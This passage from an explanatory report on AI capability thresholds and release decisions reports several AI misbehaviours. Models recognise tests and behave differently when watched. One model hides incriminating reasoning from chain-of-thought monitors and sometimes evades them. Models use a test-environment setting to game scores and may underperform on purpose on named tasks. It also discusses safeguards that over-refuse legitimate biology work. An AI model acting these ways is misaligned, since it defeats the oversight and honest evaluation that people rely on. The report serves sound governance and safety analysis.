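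$$c^* = 100 + \frac{4.605 - 1.645 \times 2.303}{0.2773} \approx 103$$

The extra attempts lower the threshold from 105.9 to about 103. A developer that ignored them and kept 105.9 would face about a 10% chance that the risk was over the limit, twice the permitted α.

This calculation assumes that R₀ already includes the attempts attackers make with a model at index 100, and that the damage per attack, the defences and σ stay the same. It also assumes that the experts did not count the extra attempts when they said that risk doubles every 5 points; otherwise, the calculation counts them twice. Attempts cannot rise in proportion forever, because at some point every capable group is already attacking as often as it can.

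The threshold with the margin drops by only 3 points because the margin had already pulled it close to 100, where both versions of the risk model agree. The best-estimate threshold falls much further, from 133.2 to 116.6. Below 100, the effect reverses. The more pessimistic team of assessors had a threshold of 72.7, and models that weak would attract fewer attempts than a model at 100, so the same assumption raises that team's threshold to 86.3. An assessor therefore needs to know the capability level at which there was last good evidence about attempts.

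### Defenders improve, but later

Defenders also react. They can use new models to find weaknesses and spend more on protection when attacks become more common. In the index example, with attempts again constant, suppose better defences halve the chance of success for every 10 points of capability. The risk then doubles every 10 points instead of every 5, and the threshold rises from 105.9 to 111.8.

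Better defences may come too late, because attackers can use a model on the day of its release, while a hospital may take a year to replace its old software. Until defences improve, a model at 111.8 has about a 10% chance of exceeding the limit. A developer should count on better defences only once they are in place, or give defenders the model first and delay the wider release.

A threshold can also make defenders careless. Brown and Cox point to the American law that shields infrastructure owners from terrorism losses, which gives them less reason to protect themselves. People who believe that AI developers will hold back dangerous models might likewise postpone their own precautions. But visible defences can also deter an attack. Risk analysis for machines leaves out this benefit because machines, such as pumps, can't be deterred.

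### Developers aim for the line

A threshold works as intended if a developer stays below it by removing a dangerous ability, for instance by leaving certain material out of the training data. But a developer could also lower the estimated risk without lowering the actual risk, either by training a model to do badly on the named tasks while it remains good at similar ones, or by choosing the assessors who give the lowest estimates.

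A model over the acceptance limit can pass even if the company is honest. Suppose the model's true index is 110, the limit is 105.5 and the test has a standard error of 3. The model has about a 7% chance of passing a single test. If ten teams each run their own version of the test, with independent errors, the chance of at least one pass is about 50%. If the company then reports the result it finds most credible, it may well end up with the lowest. Each team may believe its own result, and the report may contain no false statement.

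Developers can also favor risk estimates that suit them. Two honest teams gave thresholds of 105.9 and 72.7 for the same index, and a company ready to release a model that scores 100 would prefer the higher one. Outsiders can check whether many models score just under the limit and hardly any just over it. If so, developers are probably adjusting something to fit, though they could be adjusting the models themselves rather than the risk estimates.

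### AI systems that recognise a test

A test result is useful only if the model behaves with real users as it did in the test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that the share of test cases in which a model wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. They also found evidence that believing it is being tested makes a model act covertly less often.

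The 20.6% measures only what the model stated. A model may recognise a test without saying so, or mention the possibility and carry on as usual. System cards, which developers publish with new models, have since described recognition as a practical obstacle. According to Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo gave no formal assessment of that model because it had seen so much awareness of testing that it expected to learn little without substantial further experiments.

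The statistical effect of a model recognising tests depends on which ones it recognises. If it recognises a random fifth of them and behaves perfectly in those, the developer needs only a quarter more trials, as with graders who overlook one harmful answer in five. But a model may recognise every test in a suite because they all have the same style. The trials are then no longer independent, so 30,000 clean results may give the developer little more evidence than one.

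A clean record can even be a bad sign. Suppose assessors see a 5% chance that a model recognises the whole suite, behaves well throughout, and would misbehave elsewhere. If it does not recognise the suite, they expect at least one harmful answer with a probability of 50%. After a clean record, the chance that they are dealing with the deceptive case is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.5} \approx 9.5\%$$

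The clean record has nearly doubled the probability that the model recognises every test, because a model that does so was certain to produce a clean record. More tests in the same style cannot lower that probability.

A model may also recognise a test of dangerous abilities and do worse on it as a result. Its score then understates its ability, as it does when elicitation is weak.

### Modelling attackers who watch the defences

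A leader-follower game models an attacker who sees the defences before choosing an attack. The analyst lists each side's options and estimates what every outcome is worth to each side. The analyst then works out the attacker's best reply to each possible defence and recommends the defence that leaves the defender best off after that reply. The attacker's best reply to the recommended defence is the predicted attack.

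The right defence depends on what the attacker wants. In the two-port example without advance research, an attacker who sees the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible will hit B if the defender guards A, killing 600,000 on average, and A if the defender guards B, killing 300,000. If the defender splits the budget and defends both ports lightly, the attacker will hit B and kill 120,000 on average, so the defender should split the budget. But an attacker who cares only about succeeding will choose B whatever the defences, and then guarding B lowers the average to 60,000.

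Parnell and colleagues propose a three-stage version in which the defender invests, the attacker responds, and the defender then reacts to the attack using whatever those investments made available. Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* reports a comparison between a defender-attacker-defender model and the standard method, which showed that treating attackers' decisions like random hazards can change the ranking of risks and may understate them. For AI, the developer would move first by choosing a capability limit and safeguards, and could later suspend accounts or withdraw a hosted model.

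*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) lists common criticisms of game theory. Game theory generally assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs, which is unrealistic when attackers hide theirs. It also tends to recommend expensive protection against an opponent more ruthless and calculating than most real ones. Some games have several solutions and no clear way to choose among them.

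### Adversarial risk analysis

In 2009, David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed a compromise that *Insider threat modeling* (2019) describes as an answer to the faults of both game theory and conventional risk analysis. It models the problem from the defender's side only. The defender writes down how much she values each outcome and how likely it is for each pair of choices she and the attacker could make. She then assigns probabilities to what she does not know about the attacker, such as his goals, his resources and what he believes about her.

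A computer draws a possible attacker from these distributions, works out what that attacker would do, and repeats this many times. If 300 of 1,000 simulated attackers choose a certain attack, its probability is 30%. The defender then chooses the defence with the best expected result. This method produces the attack probability as an output, as the committee wanted, and does not assume that attackers are perfectly informed.

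A small example shows how this could be used to set a capability threshold. Suppose a group will attack if its chance of success is above some minimum, and the assessor considers every minimum from 0% to 50% equally likely. With a 5% chance of success, 10% of the simulated groups attack, so the chance of a successful attack is 0.5%. With a 10% chance of success, 20% attack, so the chance of a successful attack is 2%. Doubling the chance of success quadruples the risk, which is the assumption behind the threshold of 103. A different belief about the minimum would change how the risk rises with the chance of success. If the assessor were sure that the group would attack only once its chance of success reached 8%, the risk would be zero below that point and jump to 8% there.

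How the attacker reasons is often the hardest thing to model. He may copy past attacks, or he may try to guess what the defender expects and do something else. Banks and colleagues call uncertainty about this reasoning "concept uncertainty" and treat it separately from chance and from ignorance of the attacker's goals. Each extra layer of guessing what the other side expects requires more estimates from the assessor. They note that, except in highly structured games such as chess, people rarely go beyond two layers, which limits the work.

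Brown and Cox would still object that an assessor cannot put sensible probabilities on knowledge she lacks. They recommend listing every set of attack probabilities consistent with what she knows, and choosing the defence with the best worst-case result across those sets. In the ports example, the probability of an attack on A could be 0%, 30% or 40%, depending on what research the attackers can do.

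Adversarial risk analysis seems the most useful of these methods for setting c*, because its output can be used directly in the estimate of R(c). Taking the worst case over attackers is a good check on it. If the two methods give very different thresholds, the result depends mostly on guesses about the attackers, and whoever sets the threshold should know that.

### Thresholds that remain right after people react

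Performative prediction asks whether a forecast is still right after people have acted on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The inputs are a family of possible prediction models, a measure of error, and a map from each prediction model to the data that result from using it. A prediction model with settings θ_PS is *stable* if

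$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here D(θ_PS) is the distribution of data Z that results from using the model θ_PS, and ℓ is the error. No model in the family fits those data better, so retraining on them would change nothing.

A stable forecast does not always have the lowest average squared error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the probability of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, since the coin then has exactly a 75% chance of heads. A forecast of 83% is inaccurate, since the coin then comes up heads only about 77% of the time, but its average squared error is lower because it makes the coin more lopsided and easier to predict. If a regulator rewarded assessors only for small errors, assessors could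 benefit from influencing events as well as from estimating them well.

For a capability threshold, let T(c) be the threshold that assessors would calculate from evidence gathered while c is in force. A stable threshold is one for which T(c) = c. Suppose a threshold of 100 produces evidence that supports 106, but each point of loosening attracts attackers and lowers the next calculated threshold by a fixed amount. If the regulator starts at 106 and always adopts the latest figure, the size of this reaction decides what happens:

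| Drop in the next threshold per point of loosening | Successive thresholds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 106, 103, 104.5, 103.8 | Settles at 104 |
| 1 | 106, 100, 106, 100 | Alternates forever |
| 1.5 | 106, 97, 110.5, 90.3 | Swings ever more widely |

Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated retraining converges if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a clear bottom) and if a small change in the prediction model never causes an outsized change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. The last two rows have stable thresholds, at 103 and 102.4, but the regulator overshoots them every time. It would reach both by moving only halfway to each new figure. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a related technique for prediction models, which speeds up convergence by using the results of several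 earlier rounds.

Sometimes no stable threshold exists. Suppose attackers ignore AI models up to an index of 103, but any threshold above 103 makes an attack worth organising. The evidence then supports a threshold of 106 if the current one is 103 or lower, but only 100 if it is higher, so no threshold matches the one its own evidence supports. Such a sudden change in attackers' behaviour is plausible, since a group may attack only once its chance of success reaches a certain level.

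A regulator can still choose a safe threshold. The risk stays acceptable as long as c is no higher than T(c), and the highest threshold that meets this condition is 103. The evidence at 103 will always seem to justify raising the threshold to 106, but the regulator must not raise it, because attackers hold back only while the threshold stays low.

Methods that look for a stable point can also settle on the one with the highest risk, as in an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021). *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that performative prediction assumes responses change smoothly, instead of modeling what people want as other approaches do. The assessor then doesn't have to guess attackers' goals, but someone has to observe how they respond, and for rare catastrophes there may be nothing to observe until it is too late.

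### What helps against each response

Secret tests make it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, and varied tests make it harder for a model to recognise a test suite by its style. But outsiders cannot check a test they never see, so a regulator could publish the type of task and the scoring rule while an independent body keeps the questions. Keeping the risk estimates secret is less effective. It stops attackers from copying the official ranking, but Brown and Cox's two-port example holds even if the attackers never see the analysis. A sensible compromise would be to publish the total risk and α but withhold the ranking of attack routes.

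Independent estimators remove the incentive to pick the lowest of ten results, provided the developer cannot choose among the estimators or suppress their reports. They do not help with shared errors. If a model recognises the independent tests too, a second clean record adds little evidence. Independent experts may also disagree for good reasons, as DHS and the committee did, so someone has to decide in advance how to combine their estimates.

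Fines imposed only after a catastrophe would have to be enormous to deter companies from understating risk. Suppose a company gains $100 million by understating a risk and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being found out through a disaster. The expected fine exceeds the gain only if the fine is more than $1 trillion, which few companies could pay. If an independent body instead retests one model in ten and always detects an understated score, a fine of just over $1 billion is enough. A regulator should therefore penalise errors that it can detect early, and should also penalise unreported test runs.

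The remaining option is to tighten the threshold when people react. If attempts at a given capability level turn out to be twice as common as the assessors assumed, R₀ doubles, and the threshold in the original index example falls by 5 points to 100.9. The regulator can make this adjustment without waiting for a successful attack. It works for a hosted model, which the developer can restrict again, but comes too late for a model that people have already downloaded. The developer of a downloadable model therefore has to allow for attackers' reactions before release.

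If reported attempts automatically lower a developer's threshold, the developer has a reason not to look for them, and a count of zero may mean only that nobody looked. The count should come from an organisation that does not benefit from a low figure, such as a public incident centre that also collects reports from victims.

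## Deciding under the threshold and revising it

When a model is ready for release, its developer has a threshold, a test score and some idea of how wrong each may be. This evidence can show that the model is below the threshold or above it, or it can be inconclusive. When the uncertainty is large, the evidence is usually inconclusive, so most release decisions depend on the rule for inconclusive evidence.

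### Three outcomes and the burden of proof

Let q be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model's risk is above the limit r*. The developer has shown that the model is below the threshold if q is no more than α. It has shown that the model is above the threshold if q is at least 1 − γ, where γ is the accepted chance of wrongly calling a model too dangerous. If q is between these two values, the result is "neither".

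In the index example, with a test error of 3 points, α at 5% and γ at 10%, a model that scores 105.5 or less is shown to be below the risk limit, and one that scores 154.9 or more is shown to be above it. A model that scores 120 has about a 22% chance of being over the limit, so it is not shown to be either.

Whether the developer may release that model depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to prove that the risk is acceptable, "neither" counts as "above" and the developer may not release it. If a regulator has to prove that the risk is unacceptable, "neither" counts as "below" and the developer may release any model that scores under 154.9. At 10 points of progress a year, models would reach the second rule's limit about five years after the first's.

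The right place for the burden depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Let H be the cost of holding back a model whose risk was within the limit, and W the net cost of releasing one whose risk was over it. Releasing has the lower expected cost when

$$q < \frac{H}{H + W}$$

Suppose a six-month delay loses $500 million of benefits, and a model over the limit carries a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Over six months, the expected harm is $5 billion, or $4.5 billion after subtracting the benefits. A wrong release then costs nine times as much as a wrong delay, and the break-even q is 10%. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the break-even q falls to 1%. Choosing an α of 5% implies that a wrong release is 19 times as bad as a wrong delay, and critics can ask whether that ratio is plausible.

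Restricting a model can block legitimate work, even when the restriction is only a stricter filter. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The company still bars work, such as virology and toxicology, that could also help weapons makers. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

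A biologist whose request is blocked complains the same day, but nobody hears about the attack that a filter prevented. A developer that adjusts its safeguards mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them too far.

### How developers have handled "neither"

In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI treated an unsettled result as if the model had reached the threshold. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help with weapons that called for them. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer by itself. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

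The same question arose in cybersecurity a year later with Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical threshold. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI thus accepted the burden of proof as the developer, and did so before release, which makes sense for a model that could do damage from inside the company.

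By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to call Astra Critical. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a program that runs code in web browsers. During that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

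It is much easier to show that a model is above a capability threshold than to show that it is below it. A few successes prove that an ability exists, while many failures may only mean that the testers did not elicit it.

OpenAI released Astra two days later, although the model was above the threshold. It did so because it believed its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", a criterion that includes neither r* nor α.

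Biology was less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High threshold, each with an "indicative" pass mark based on how experts performed. Astra refuses many biology questions, which would make it look less capable, so OpenAI also reports scores that count each refusal as a success.

| Test | Score | With refusals as successes | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
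| Troubleshooting in virology, with images | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Changing only the scoring rule moves the tacit knowledge test from below its threshold to above it. With three of the four tests above their thresholds, OpenAI decided to treat Astra "precautionarily" as High. It said further laboratory trials might change that conclusion.

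For the Critical threshold in biology, by contrast, OpenAI in effect required proof that the model was above the threshold. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four current tests. It came closest on a test of predicting which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI concluded that the model did not need to be treated as Critical. It may well be right, since the other three results were far from their thresholds. But the same document describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a score below a threshold does not show that the model's capability is below it. OpenAI also says that setting the threshold was difficult for three of the four tests.

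Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not as having reached the threshold for novel ones. Anthropic nevertheless released the model with the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so users get much the same protection as if the company had declared the threshold crossed. However, the official record lists the threshold as not crossed, and the next model will be compared with that record.

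This matters because the finding already depends on earlier ones. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". On 1 September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty. Three weeks later it argued that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had led it to judge that model below the threshold. Comparing each model with the last saves a lot of testing, but if the June judgment was wrong, the September ones probably are too. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, said the newest automated test it knew of for this threshold dated from 28 May.

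### What safeguards are worth

Once a model is above the threshold, the decision depends on residual risk. In the index example, safeguards that stop nine attacks in ten divide the risk by ten, which raises the threshold from 105.9 to 122.5. This assumes the developer is certain that the safeguards work that well. If there is a 20% chance that they do nothing, the threshold rises only to 116.6.

A chance like that is realistic. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for help with biological weapons, were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this itself and downgraded a verdict it had published in February. Contractors are presumably less dangerous than the general public, but no test of how well the classifiers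 detect dangerous requests would have revealed that they were switched off.

Safeguard measurements also need careful reading. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of nearly five, which would correspond to about 11 points in the index example. However, OpenAI says it designed its fixed sets of attacks to defeat earlier models, so we would expect the older model to do worse on them. Attackers will now design prompts to defeat Astra. On the other hand, these tests leave out the classifiers that OpenAI adds in the finished product.

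Some safeguards get weaker as models get more capable. OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. If this trend continues, the risk that remains with safeguards in place will rise faster with capability than the risk without them, and a threshold based on today's monitors will be too high.

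### Safety cases and the multiplication of doubt

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has a top claim, such as "the risk of catastrophe from this model is below r*", and breaks it into sub-claims that somebody can check. One sub-claim might be that the model cannot plan a whole attack, and another that the monitors would catch an attempt.

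When the top claim needs every sub-claim to be true, confidence falls quickly. If there are n independent sub-claims, each with probability p, then

$$P(\text{top claim}) = p^n$$

If eight sub-claims are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is about 66%. To be 95% sure of the top claim, the author would need to be about 99.4% sure of each sub-claim. If the sub-claims are not independent, eight at 95% each could give a probability anywhere from 60%, if no two can fail together, to 95%, if they all fail together.

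Sub-claims that back each other up have the opposite effect. The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, on misalignment contains both kinds. It rests on eight main claims. One is that threat modelling is sufficient, and if that claim fails, it could undermine much of the rest. Another is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Four separate lines of evidence support this claim, two that make such misalignment "unlikely" and two that make it "somewhat unlikely".

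Anthropic gives these likelihoods in words. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, each starting from even odds. If the four lines of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule gives a combined probability of about 2%. If they all rest on the same underlying evidence, the probability is at least 20%. "Very unlikely" is a fair description of 2% but not of 20%, so the conclusion depends on how much the evidence overlaps.

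Safety cases have mostly not incorporated the attempts made in 2025 and 2026 to quantify AI risk. Murray and colleagues put numbers on a risk model for cyberattacks, while Anthropic grades each step of its argument in words. Touzet and colleagues explain this gap by noting that a safety case does not aim to estimate the likelihood or severity of a harm, or to list every scenario, so it cannot replace a risk model. They recommend that risk models inform safety cases, that independent experts audit the models, and that regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

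Outside review can show where a case is weak. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument from February that catastrophic risk from automated research by its models was very low, and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. If the developer has the burden of proof, an unsupported safety case puts the model in the "neither" category, however low the risk really is. METR also published an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report, but recommended that readers use the original.

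### Twenty releases

Even when the chance of error in each decision is low, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of decisions. Suppose developers make 20 independent decisions, each about a model just over the limit and each with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting it. The chance that they wrongly release at least one model is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20).

This is close to a worst case, because a model far over the limit would rarely pass, and releasing a model under it would not be a mistake. But developers have a commercial reason to build models close to the limit.

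The simplest remedy is to divide α equally among the decisions. To limit the chance of any wrong release among 20 decisions to 5%, each decision gets an α of 0.25%. As with equal shares of a risk limit, this works however the errors are related. It also makes the passing score much stricter. In the index example, the highest score that passes drops from 105.5 to 85.8.

Most of that strictness is unnecessary if all 20 decisions use the same risk model, because they share that model's error and only the 3-point test error is new each time. If all 20 AI models score exactly at the acceptance limit, a limit of about 100.2 keeps the chance that any of them exceeds r* at 5%. A developer should therefore divide only the test error among the decisions and count the shared error once. Decisions based on separate test teams and separate risk models would need something closer to equal shares.

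The shares need not be equal. A developer might reserve 3% for one major release and divide 2% among minor updates, as long as it commits to this before seeing any results. Updates have to count against the budget, or a developer could split one large improvement into ten small releases that each get a new 5%. The budget also has to cover a stated period. If it renews at 5% every year, the chance of at least one wrong release over 20 years could again reach 64%.

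### When to revise the threshold

A fixed review schedule is useful but too slow on its own. Anthropic expects to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whereas OpenAI's view of Astra changed within days. Some events should trigger a review whenever they happen.

Incidents are the most obvious reason to revise a risk rating. In July 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as "very low". In August, after incidents involving its models, it raised its rating for catastrophic misalignment risk to "low". The revision was in the right direction, but no published rule linked the new rating to any particular action.

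Bayesian updating gives such a rule. Recall the two teams whose estimates of the risk at index 100 differ by a factor of 100, with 90% of the weight on the optimistic team and a joint threshold of 95.6. Suppose the optimistic team's risk model also predicts one serious but limited incident a year, and the pessimistic team's predicts four. If four happen, and incidents occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of exactly that number was 1.5% under the first model and 19.5% under the second. The weight on the pessimistic team becomes

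$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.195}{0.10 \times 0.195 + 0.90 \times 0.015} \approx 59\%$$

and the threshold falls to about 77. After a year in which somebody looked for incidents and found none, that weight would fall to about 0.6% and the threshold would rise to about 105. Small incidents can thus do what the absence of a catastrophe cannot, and distinguish between the teams in a single year.

New elicitation methods should trigger a review too. If someone finds a way to get 8 more index points out of existing models, every score obtained without it is about 8 points too low. That includes the scores of models already on sale, which the developer should retest first.

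Failed forecasts are a less obvious sign that a risk model may be wrong. Assessors can publish a 90% range for each quantity they expect to observe, such as next year's number of attempted attacks. If the assessors are well calibrated and their errors are independent, about one range in ten will miss. Four or more misses in ten would then happen only about 1.3% of the time, so a rule could require a new risk model after four misses in ten.

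Broken tests need the same treatment. OpenAI is retiring a test in which models predict which proteins bind to a target, on which Astra scored 0.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6%. It is doing so partly because some intermediate versions of the model used the name of a setting in the test environment to work out how many correct answers each question had. OpenAI reported the old results one last time alongside those of the replacement tests, and other developers should do the same when they retire a test.

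### Stopping a limit from moving with the model

A threshold is of little use if the developer raises it whenever a model reaches it. It is hard for outsiders to prove that a developer is doing this, because an honest developer would also want to improve the wording as a model approaches the threshold. That is when developers learn the most about it.

According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic had reworded its threshold for novel weapons by late May 2026. The old wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording requires that a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification and not a substantive change. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* objects that it narrows the threshold to one way of helping.

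The timing is awkward for Anthropic. About two weeks after the new wording appeared, the company judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That sounds close to crossing the threshold under the old wording, which Constantin reports as "significantly help", though Anthropic did not say in that sentence whether the help extended to novel weapons. The new wording is easier to test, but readers cannot tell whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the threshold under the old one. Anthropic could have settled this by publishing a verdict under both.

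The threshold in force when a developer starts training a model should apply to that model, and any model assessed soon after a change should be judged against both the old and new thresholds. A tighter threshold can take effect at once, but a looser one should require a fixed waiting period, approval from someone who does not profit from the release, and new evidence about harm, such as better defences or a more accurate risk model. A model reaching the threshold is not evidence that the threshold was too low.

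### A checklist for a published threshold

None of the company frameworks of 2026 described earlier would pass the second item on this list.

1. Does the threshold name a harm, its severity, a period and the people who can use the model, tightly enough for two readers to agree afterwards whether the harm happened?
2. Are r* and α numbers or ranges, and did somebody other than the developer choose or approve them?
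3. Does the limit cover total risk or added risk, and does any baseline have a fixed date?
4. Can a reader follow the calculation from the risk limit to the capability level and see how large the margin is?
5. What happens to the threshold if the risk model is wrong, and is there a second argument that rests on different evidence?
6. Did the developer choose the tests and scoring rules before seeing results, and are some tasks hard enough for a model at the threshold to fail?
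7. Is the acceptance limit far enough below the threshold to cover test error, weak elicitation and progress until the next test?
8. What does the developer do with a model that is shown to be neither below nor above?
9. How does the developer know that its safeguards work and are switched on, and how high is the risk if one of them fails completely?
10. Does the estimate allow for attackers who read the threshold and models that recognise a test?
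11. How many releases share α, and do minor updates count?
12. Which events force a revision, how soon, and who has to agree before the limit can rise?
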